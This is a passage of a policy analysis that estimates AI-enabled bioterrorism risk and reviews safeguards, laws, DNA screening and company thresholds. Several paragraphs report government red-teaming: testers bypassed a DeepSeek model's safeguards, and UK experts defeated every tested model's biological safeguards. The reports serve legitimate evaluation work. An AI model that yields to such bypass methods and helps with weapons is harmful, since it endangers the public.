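The trial in the scenario would measure only the improvement among science graduates. Counting only that improvement raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that AI helps PhDs and other people, which raises it to 0.69%. The increase from 0.69% to 1.1% comes from his assumption that people in the two less expert groups would be twice as likely to try once they had a better chance of success. This assumption is plausible, since a plotter is more likely to start a project that looks feasible, but the trial would provide no evidence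 for it. About two-thirds of the added risk comes from effects that the trial wouldn't measure.

### How many deaths?

In GovAI's model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year without AI to 14,000 with it. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure used by the US government, so the extra 12,000 deaths equal a loss of about $100 billion a year. Dividing those 12,000 deaths by the increase in the annual probability of an epidemic, from 0.15% to 1.0%, implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

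But the model's stated average toll of 2.5 million would add about 21,000 deaths a year. The discrepancy probably arises because 2,000 and 14,000 are medians. A few simulations with very large tolls pull the average far above the median, and a planner who wants to minimise expected deaths needs the average. In the AI scenario, 90% of the simulated results fell between 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year. If the results roughly follow a log-normal curve, the average is about four times the median, and AI would add nearly 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

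(A summary on GovAI's website gives different figures again. The yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and the added toll is about 10,000 deaths.)

The expected toll also depends on how much weight the modeller gives the worst epidemics. Most of the estimates that Righetti compared put the average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced this to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. His own range ends at 10 million. In the curves that Cirillo and Taleb, and separately Corral, fitted to historical epidemics, most of the expected deaths come from events many times larger than that. Righetti may be right to give such events little weight, because an attacker might not be able to make a virus that bad, but this is a judgement about attackers, and data on past epidemics can't confirm or refute it.

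The next table shows how added deaths change with the average toll and the number of capable people who would try. Righetti's range for the willingness of PhDs extends about tenfold in each direction, so the columns cover a similar range.

| Average toll | A tenth as many try | Righetti's estimate | Ten times as many try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 | 340 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 1.4 million | 1,200 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
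| 4.5 million | 3,800 | 38,000 | 380,000 |

The highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest. When Righetti raised only science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the total stayed below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raised only their willingness, to one in a million, it stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, it exceeded 100,000. A tool that makes weapons easier to build is therefore much more dangerous if it also persuades people to try building one.

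AI that could identify new epidemic viruses would also raise the death toll. In that scenario, Righetti increases the chance that a release causes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, so a planner who looked only at the probability would miss most of the change.

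### Do other experts agree?

Righetti paid six specialists and five superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) to review the model and enter their own numbers. Their combined medians were somewhat lower than his, with AI raising the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. Taken separately, the specialists expected AI to add only 2,000 deaths a year, from 5,000 to 7,000. For some inputs, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. All the reviewers had read his draft before answering, which probably drew their estimates towards his.

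In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported forecasts from a larger group of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This estimate should be higher than Righetti's 0.15%, because the question wasn't limited to lone attackers.

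The same experts then considered 13 possible advances in AI. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median estimate rose to 1.5%, and some other advances had effects of similar size. An increase from 0.3% to 1.5% would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. With an average toll of 1.4 million, the same increase would add about 17,000.

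Experts and superforecasters gave similar results overall, but people within each group disagreed widely. In the answers Righetti used from the same survey, estimates of how many people could make a virus varied by several orders of magnitude. Each group also split over whether anyone already knew of a design that could start an epidemic, with some thinking it likely and others unlikely. A median of 0.3% can therefore hide disagreement about whether the attack is possible at all.

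### The test that AI passed early

By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the test. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also reached a second of the 13 capabilities, performing well on long questions about creating biological threats.

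Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. But they gave that estimate when they thought the test was much harder for AI than it was. AI passing five years early could mean that dangerous AI is arriving sooner, or that the test measures danger less well than it seemed to. The Active Site trial somewhat supports the second explanation, because participants with access to o3 still rarely completed the core tasks.

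Another forecast also suggests that the experts treated the test as a sign of wider progress. They put the yearly risk at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, which sounds far more dangerous than passing a written test. Perhaps they assumed that AI able to pass the test by early 2026 would be much more capable in other ways by 2028. If so, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% includes the effects of those other advances, and a company could not remove the added risk just by making its model fail this one test.

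No public trial has shown AI enabling even 10% of non-experts to make influenza, the lower of the two levels that the study considered.

### What safeguards might achieve

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the experts about two sets of safeguards. In the first, AI companies would keep their most capable models private and make it harder for users to get around the models' restrictions. In the second, governments would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. With both in place, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, meaning the safeguards would remove about 90% of the risk that AI had added.

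This is encouraging, but it is a forecast of how well safeguards would work, not a measurement. It combines a rule for AI companies with a rule for DNA suppliers, and the DNA rule would also stop some attackers who never used AI. Keeping models private also matters a great deal, because if anyone can download an equally capable model, restrictions on the private ones will mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

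### A survey with much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a project led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk over three rounds, and participants could revise their answers after seeing other people's. For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts on average estimated a 21% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. The average estimate was still above 10% with what the survey called pragmatic mitigations.

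In the biosecurity study, the median expert's estimate of 1.5% a year equates to about 7% over five years. The two surveys asked about different events, so the remaining threefold gap may not reflect disagreement. Saeri and colleagues counted cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as well as CBRN weapons. They also defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something less tangible, such as democracy. A computer virus that shut down banks could therefore qualify without killing anyone.

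The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,400 deaths. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people would therefore count as a catastrophe if the experts converted its deaths into money, but not if they considered only the death toll.

Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Participants in the larger survey divided their probability among five levels of harm, with catastrophe the highest, so someone with no idea what would happen might have put 20% on each. The panel may also have been more worried than most people, since anyone who spends three rounds rating AI risks presumably thinks those risks matter. Its members were specialists in AI rather than in biological weapons.

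The full set of answers also looks high. The experts gave at least 18 of the 24 risks a 10% or greater chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but it would probably still be higher than most respondents expected. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. The survey is more useful for comparing the 24 risks with one another than for estimating the chance of a biological attack.

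### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk that AI adds in GovAI's main scenario. It would prevent 6,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $52 billion at $8.75 million each. The safeguard is worth having if all its costs, including those to legitimate research, come to less than that. Other estimates of the added risk give different limits:

| Estimate of the added risk | Deaths added a year | Deaths prevented by halving it | Highest worthwhile cost |
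| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The specialist reviewers' medians | 2,000 | 1,000 | $9 billion |
| All reviewers' medians | 6,000 | 3,000 | $26 billion |
| Righetti's median | 12,000 | 6,000 | $52 billion |
| Righetti's average, if log-normal | 48,000 | 24,000 | $210 billion |

If AI had reached the two thresholds, a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would be worth its cost on all four estimates. If nobody knows whether it has, the break-even formula gives the probability above which a safeguard is worthwhile. For one costing $5 billion a year, that probability is about 10% using Righetti's median and 57% using the specialists' figures.

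These benefits are spread across the world. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if deaths were evenly distributed, halving the added risk would save about 250 American lives a year, worth $2.2 billion. A US agency that counted only domestic benefits could reject a $5 billion safeguard, even though its worldwide benefits would be ten times its cost.

Righetti's model doesn't include the harm to legitimate research, which could determine whether a restriction is worthwhile. The lost time is probably affordable. If a filter took ten hours a year from each of 500,000 biologists, at $100 an hour, the total would be $500 million. Lost discoveries could do far more harm. Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide, so a restriction that slowed medical research enough to leave cancer deaths 0.06% higher would cancel out the 6,000 lives saved. Most cancer research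 has little to do with making contagious viruses, and a well-designed filter wouldn't block it. Vaccine research is harder to separate from dangerous research.

One option is to give trusted scientists access and block everyone else. In Righetti's model, if every laboratory biology PhD kept the full benefit of AI and nobody else got any, about 88% of the added risk would disappear. Most of the scientists who need such help would still have it. This estimate assumes that AI mainly helps beginners. If AI helps trained people more than Righetti thinks, the policy would leave more of the risk in place. The estimate also assumes that beginners can't borrow a scientist's account or download another model.

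Righetti favours targeted measures of this kind, including filtering a model's answers, removing dangerous material from its training data and controlling access. He compares them to requiring seatbelts instead of banning cars. That seems right on his numbers, because a benefit of $52 billion a year justifies considerable inconvenience for people who want help with dangerous viruses, but would not justify withholding AI from medicine.

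### Pricing disasters as insurers do

Righetti's method works only for an attack that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that AI might cause disasters that no analyst has imagined, and that people tend to expect future dangers to resemble past ones. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, while a separate group of insurance specialists estimates the probability and cost of each. Officials would then combine the results, and the process would start again.

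The proposal builds on something the US government already does. Under its terrorism insurance programme, it gives insurers detailed descriptions of imaginary attacks, such as a dirty bomb in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this to AI with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes that happen by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the average loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss from each, which is the expected-loss rule again. But an analyst can't estimate either number without some idea of what might happen.

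An estimate based only on past AI catastrophes of this kind would be zero. Suppose an estimate instead covers three separate hypothetical disasters, with yearly chances of 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01% and losses of $100 billion, $500 billion and $5 trillion. The expected loss is $0.1 billion + $0.25 billion + $0.5 billion, or $0.85 billion a year. The least likely disaster contributes the most to this total and is also the easiest to overlook.

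Writing scenarios is a good way to find gaps in a plan, and having other people price them is sensible because authors tend to believe their own stories. Carpenter and colleagues expect outside pricing to reduce both excessive pessimism and complacency. Each added detail should make a scenario less likely but often makes it more convincing, and an underwriter who didn't write it may be better at noticing this. But if two scenarios describe the same disaster in different words, the total counts it twice, so the estimated risk could rise every year as writers add scenarios, even if they discover no new danger.

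The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise only estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, which they can work out from their policies. They don't estimate how likely the attack is, which is the part they find hardest. Underwriters have a strong incentive to price a risk correctly when they have to pay the claims. Without that incentive, a probability they give the government is another expert opinion. The proposal would probably improve estimates of C more than estimates of p.

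### Problems with the models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 22 experts, and much of the criticism in it applies to the estimates above.

Most models treat their inputs as independent because estimating the connections between them is a lot of work. Five inputs have ten possible pairs, and ten inputs have 45. Ignoring the connections can make the risk look too low. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes ten times as many people capable of an attack, and a 50% chance that it makes capable people ten times as willing to try. If the two are independent, they multiply the risk by about 30 on average. If they always occur together, the average is about 50. Righetti partly deals with this by manually raising willingness in the AI scenario, which at least makes the assumption visible.

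Models also tend to describe a single moment, but police and DNA suppliers would respond to a failed plot, and attackers would adapt in turn. Jackson and colleagues warn that one typical attack may not represent even a year of such changes. Modellers could include these responses, but each would require more numbers that nobody knows. Participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when the data were so poor, since it can make a guess look precise. Righetti's six inputs are a reasonable compromise by that standard.

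Many estimates cover only a fraction of the possible attacks, so they are better read as lower limits. Righetti says this of his own model, which leaves out states and larger groups. A lower limit can justify a safeguard that is worthwhile even at that figure, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

The hardest problem is checking whether any of these models is right. No lone attacker has caused an epidemic, so there are no cases to compare with Righetti's model. A decade without one would be little evidence either way, because it has a 90% chance in his AI scenario and a 98.5% chance without AI. Uplift will also become harder to measure, because once most plotters use AI for something, researchers will have few recent cases without it for comparison.

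Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models instead of looking for the best one. If models with different assumptions rank the same safeguard first, a government can act on that ranking even when their death toll estimates differ widely. Righetti's model and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey seem to agree. AI multiplies the yearly risk by about seven in the model and five in the survey, and both suggest that targeted safeguards could remove most of the increase. But Righetti used the survey to choose some of his inputs, and the institute recommended the superforecasters who reviewed his work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

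Researchers can still test parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing its inputs with the results of randomised trials. Their participants generally favoured updating models when an important new AI system or piece of evidence appears, as well as on fixed dates. In Righetti's model, the results of a new laboratory trial could replace the guess about how many graduates can make a virus. The model also depends on how many of them would want to, which no trial could measure, and a tenfold error in that number changes the expected deaths tenfold.

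## How the reasoning appears in AI laws, state testing and company thresholds

Lawmakers and AI companies cannot reliably estimate expected deaths, so they attach duties to things they can observe, such as the computing power used to train a model or its score on a biology test. Some of these triggers also require a minimum level of harm, some a minimum likelihood, and some neither.

### Two American definitions of catastrophe

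California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

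This toll is low compared with the attacks that dominate weapons planning. The Tokyo subway attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, so a similar attack with expert help from AI would qualify if deaths and serious injuries count together. The anthrax letters infected 22 people and cost nearly $500 million, so a repeat would not qualify. An earlier draft set the limit at more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. If attack sizes follow the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorism, about 2.6 times as many attacks exceed 50 as exceed 100. The change hardly matters for a contagious disease, because an epidemic that kills 10,000 people passes either limit.

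SB 53 doesn't define "material" or set a numerical threshold for likelihood. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a 1988 case about company disclosures, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If a court read SB 53 the same way, a one-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths could be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths was not. That would be close to an expected-loss rule, but a court might instead read "material" as a test of likelihood alone.

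New York's RAISE Act had a stricter test when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That requirement excludes nearly every case for which people make the "low probability, high impact" argument. An epidemic with a 1% chance each year is foreseeable, but few people would call it probable, so a developer whose model had raised the yearly chance from 0.15% to 1.0%, as in GovAI's scenario, could have argued that the Act didn't apply.

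The governor signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026, effective 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the old definition with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and its text matches SB 53 almost word for word (New York State Senate, 2026). The two states therefore now set the same fairly low threshold for harm and use the same likelihood test, which is easy to meet and hard to define precisely.

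Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines the capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does when a model reaches them. Neither law sets those levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Because the fines are tied to the company's own framework, a company can limit its exposure by promising less. A separate bill before the New York State Senate, which was in committee in May 2026, would require minimum standards by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It would at least let a regulator, rather than each company, decide what is unreasonable.

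### What the American laws count

The two laws cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework. The laws use computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for the likelihood of harm, but either proxy can fail. Developers may learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, and California's legislators acknowledged that smaller firms' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future. The laws also cover only models trained on broad data for general use, so a biological design tool would probably fall outside them, however dangerous its designs were.

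Legislators handled the problem of the shifting baseline better. Both laws exclude information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives it.

These laws require a catastrophe to be a single incident, so they leave out harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If ten unconnected people each used a model's advice to poison and kill 30 people, 300 people would die, but none of the ten cases would meet the definition. The poisonings would still be crimes, and the victims' families could sue.

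Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger. These reports could eventually supply some of the evidence that models of AI risk lack. But a "critical safety incident" mostly means one in which someone has already been harmed, so a plot that a company's filters stopped would usually not appear in these reports.

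### The European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that signs the safety chapter must always assess four risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reprints the text, defines CBRN risk as including significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the potential impact of an attack. Lower barriers raise p in the expected-loss formula and a greater impact raises C, so either effect is enough for a model to pose this risk.

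The Code sets no minimum toll or probability. Companies have to estimate both themselves, and can do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high" in a matrix, or as a percentage range and a range of damage in euros. The Code also lists features that make a risk more serious. A deliberate epidemic has two of them, because its harm is difficult to reverse and a small number of people can cause it.

A company can then decide whether a risk is acceptable without using its estimate of the probability. To make that judgment, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add estimates of risk to these definitions. A company could therefore estimate that an attack is unlikely, file the estimate, and base its decision entirely on a biology test. That may be a weakness if the estimate is good, but if the estimate could be wrong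 by a factor of a thousand, the test score is probably the better guide.

A signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model. If a tier begins at a score of 50% on some test, and testers think better prompting could add ten points, the company should treat 40% as the limit. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced it. Neither American law contains such a rule, so the Code is stricter about what a company must do after finding a danger, though it defines danger in less detail.

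| | Minimum toll | Likelihood | Main trigger for duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Computing power and revenue |
| New York, June 2025 text | 100 people or $1 billion | "Probable consequence" | Spending on computing |
| New York, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California |
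| EU Code | None | The company's own estimate | Computing power, then capability tiers |

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it. If the threshold covered hundreds of ordinary models, regulators would have to spread their attention over systems that add almost nothing to the risk.

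### Testing by governments

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes in a sealed container to a briefing next to the White House. According to RAND, they held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Officials remembered the test tubes, but Casagrande had not demonstrated the assembly, and most beginners in the Active Site trial later failed at that kind of work. Governments have since set up institutes to measure AI's capabilities more systematically.

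The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a short section on biosecurity that gives no death toll or probability. It treats AI as a possible new route to dangerous pathogens. The plan recommends that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that the government keep testing AI for national security risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is responsible for the testing and works with developers under voluntary agreements.

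CAISI can compare American models with foreign ones that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method to bypass safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI had an interest in that result because its job includes promoting American AI, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. The requests covered many kinds of misuse, and the figures measure how often the models answered, not whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

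The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before and after release, and focuses partly on how hard their biological safeguards are to defeat. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way around the older model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the newer one's. They still succeeded with every system they tested. Seven hours of expert work would probably deter a curious teenager, but not a group willing to spend a year in a laboratory.

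Government testers have access to secret information about weapons, which most companies lack, and they don't profit when a model passes. But neither institute can stop a release. The EU's drafters admired the British institute for recruiting leading researchers even though it has no regulation to enforce. They urged the EU's AI Office, which does have regulation to enforce, to expand its safety unit to 100 people. Officials can learn about one or two steps on an attack pathway from a test, but in Britain and the United States the company usually decides how much risk is too much.

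The White House accord of September 2026 leaves that arrangement in place. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but the check is of limited use if the promises don't specify an acceptable level of risk.

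### Screening DNA orders

Some safeguards work whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls DNA synthesis oversight and AI model safeguards the two critical choke points. Screening is attractive for a rare threat because a supplier can decide whether a customer should have a sequence without estimating how much AI would help an attacker.

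Presidents Biden and Trump both made federal research money conditional on using DNA suppliers that screen orders, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The detailed rules came much later, when the White House released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Under the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. These suppliers verify both the customer and the sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must write the standards and tests.

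The policy works through funding, so it doesn't bind a private buyer who receives no federal money. It will protect the public from such buyers only if suppliers that want federal customers get certified and then screen all their customers. As of mid-November, Congress had passed no general law on biosecurity, and the main federal rules with legal penalties cover only listed agents and toxins. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms, including some DNA suppliers, asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Firms that already pay for screening would gain if their cheaper competitors had to do it too, but the request also makes sense on security grounds.

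Partial screening coverage gives less protection than the percentage of suppliers covered suggests. If 80% of suppliers screened perfectly and attackers chose among all suppliers at random, screening would stop 80% of attackers. But an attacker who looked for a supplier that didn't screen would avoid screening every time. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) argues for treating adoption as a spectrum, with low-cost first steps for suppliers and countries that can't yet afford a full system. That should bring in more suppliers than an all-or-nothing standard would, though a determined attacker would still look mainly for the supplier with the weakest screening.

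AI may also make screening harder. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening tools don't recognise. It adds that such designs may not work, and so may pose no danger. The new American rules leave a gap here, because the screening policy applies to suppliers and their customers, not to the developers of design tools. A separate White House policy on high-risk research, released in July 2026, permits purely computational work unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. Screening might therefore miss a dangerous design, even though it would be one of the few official checks before someone made it in a laboratory.

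### Nine layers

RAND published a broader plan in August 2026. The plan describes AI-enabled biological weapons as a potentially catastrophic but manageable risk and sets out nine strategies aimed at a range of possible attackers, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Governments, scientists, public health agencies and technology companies would each have a role.

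Layered safeguards can stop most attackers even if each layer is weak. If each of nine safeguards independently stopped 20% of the attackers who reached it, together they would stop 1 − 0.8^9, or 87%. But if every safeguard stopped only the same unskilled 20%, nine would stop no more attackers than one. The actual share is presumably between 20% and 87%, and is likely to be lower for the most capable groups, which account for much of the risk. Planners would therefore do better to combine safeguards that require different skills to defeat, such as a model's filters, a supplier's customer checks and a police investigation, than to add more filters.

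Some layers of defense reduce the harm from an attack instead of its likelihood. In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* made AI the sixteenth of its technology priorities. The commission wants the government to invest in disease surveillance, diagnostics, treatments and ways of tracing an attack to its source, as well as in testing AI models. Most of these investments would also help in a natural epidemic.

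### Thresholds in place of probabilities

GovAI's model of lone attackers multiplies six numbers. A company can test one of them fairly directly: the share of people who could make a virus with its AI model's help. It can learn a little about some of the others, such as whether the AI model would help an attacker plan a release, but it can't test how many people would want to try. Companies therefore set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards, and treat an AI model that reaches it as though the result of multiplying all six numbers had become too large.

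OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known threat. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the baseline stays fixed as AI improves. The framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is at least 20 times the toll in California's law. The "High" rating depends on a model's ability, and the framework gives no probability that this ability would lead to severe harm.

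Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons, which would mainly increase the number of people who could attack. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, so a model that reached it would mainly increase the toll of the worst attack. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

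This division is reasonable because the two levels need different safeguards. A filter that stops novices from asking about known weapons may let through a specialist's question about an unfamiliar virus, as Anthropic found when it reviewed how scientists had used its models. But it is hard to tell when a model has crossed from one level to the other. Anthropic no longer rules out that its models could give sophisticated users meaningful help, though such help could fall well short of CB-2. This suggests that the company's confidence about CB-2 rests more on expert judgement than on a test the model clearly failed.

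A threshold also doesn't account for how many people use the model. Two models with the same score can pose very different risks if one has a thousand times as many users or is free to download without any filters. The EU Code lists the number of users and the method of release among the sources of risk that companies should consider, but it doesn't require the tiers to include them.

### What "cannot rule out" does

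In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described its approach as precautionary. Anthropic had done much the same two months earlier with Claude Opus 4. This approach shifts the usual burden of proof from those who want to restrict a product to its developer, who must show that it is safe or accept the restrictions.

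Because the evidence is so thin, the result often depends on what a company assumes when the data are inconclusive. The Active Site trial, for example, was too small to settle whether AI helped with the core laboratory tasks. A company that needed proof of harm would conclude that the models had passed, while one that needed to rule out a doubling would conclude from the same data that they had failed.

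A large developer could afford a trial that gives better evidence, but the delay from running it would still be a problem. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people completed the tasks with or without it, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out that AI doubles the completion rate. That is six times as many people as Active Site recruited, and would cost about $11 million if the cost rose in proportion.

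Like Cheney's one percent doctrine, precaution means acting on a possibility, but it is easier to defend here because the response is less burdensome and, unlike an epidemic, reversible. OpenAI can loosen a filter if later tests are reassuring.

However, filters also block people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose users send a model ten million questions about biology, and 100 of them come from someone with bad intentions. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and blocks only 1% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the model could never have helped an attacker, the company has blocked those harmless questions for no benefit. Some of the people affected will be working on vaccines. Others will move to a model with weaker safeguards, which reduces the benefit of the filter even if the danger is real.

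A precautionary label can also become permanent. No trial can show that uplift is exactly zero, so a company can always say it hasn't ruled out the danger. After a few years, outsiders could have no way to tell whether "High" means that a model is dangerous or that nobody has tested it properly. A developer that applies the label as a precaution should say what result would persuade it to remove the label. Planning a trial with a stated limit on uplift would be enough.

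### Do companies say how much risk they accept?

Regulators in older industries often set a numerical limit on risk. Aircraft designers, for example, have to show that a catastrophic system failure is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. A report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) on a meeting about risk tiers recommends a similar approach for AI where modelling is possible, and structured judgement where it isn't. Regulators can use numbers to see how much harm a capability is likely to cause, and whether a safeguard reduces the likelihood of that harm or its severity.

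*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. One requirement is that a company state the maximum risk it will accept as a probability and severity of harm. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, numerical or otherwise. On that evidence, no company had properly stated its tolerance as a probability and severity, let alone as the product of the two.

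Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The reviewers work for SaferAI and based the criteria on the approach to managing AI risk that SaferAI promotes, so low scores partly reflect disagreement with that approach. They also judged what companies had written, not what they did. A fairer benchmark in the review is the 54% a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. That is three times the median, so impossible standards can explain only part of the shortfall.

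A few thresholds contain numbers. In August 2025 xAI said it would accept a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This is better than a threshold like "acceptable" because anyone can check it. But it only measures how well the filters work, and one in 20 might be safe for a weak model but far too many for a strong one.

Companies understandably avoid stating how many deaths they would tolerate. The number would look terrible in a newspaper, and lawyers for the victims of an attack would use it in court. But a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk even if it never states a number. In GovAI's main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. A company willing to accept 1,000 would need safeguards that removed 92% of the added risk, which is about what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought private models and DNA screening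 could achieve together. If it would accept only 100, the safeguards would have to remove more than 99%.

There is also a good technical reason for reluctance. Aircraft designers can measure how often parts fail, but the AI estimates could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, so a company could meet almost any target by choosing convenient assumptions. A capability threshold is harder to manipulate this way. It is probably best to use the model of expected deaths to decide roughly where a threshold should be, publish the assumptions, and then hold the company to the threshold. The reviewers favour a similar link, pairing each measure of danger with one of how well the safeguards work.

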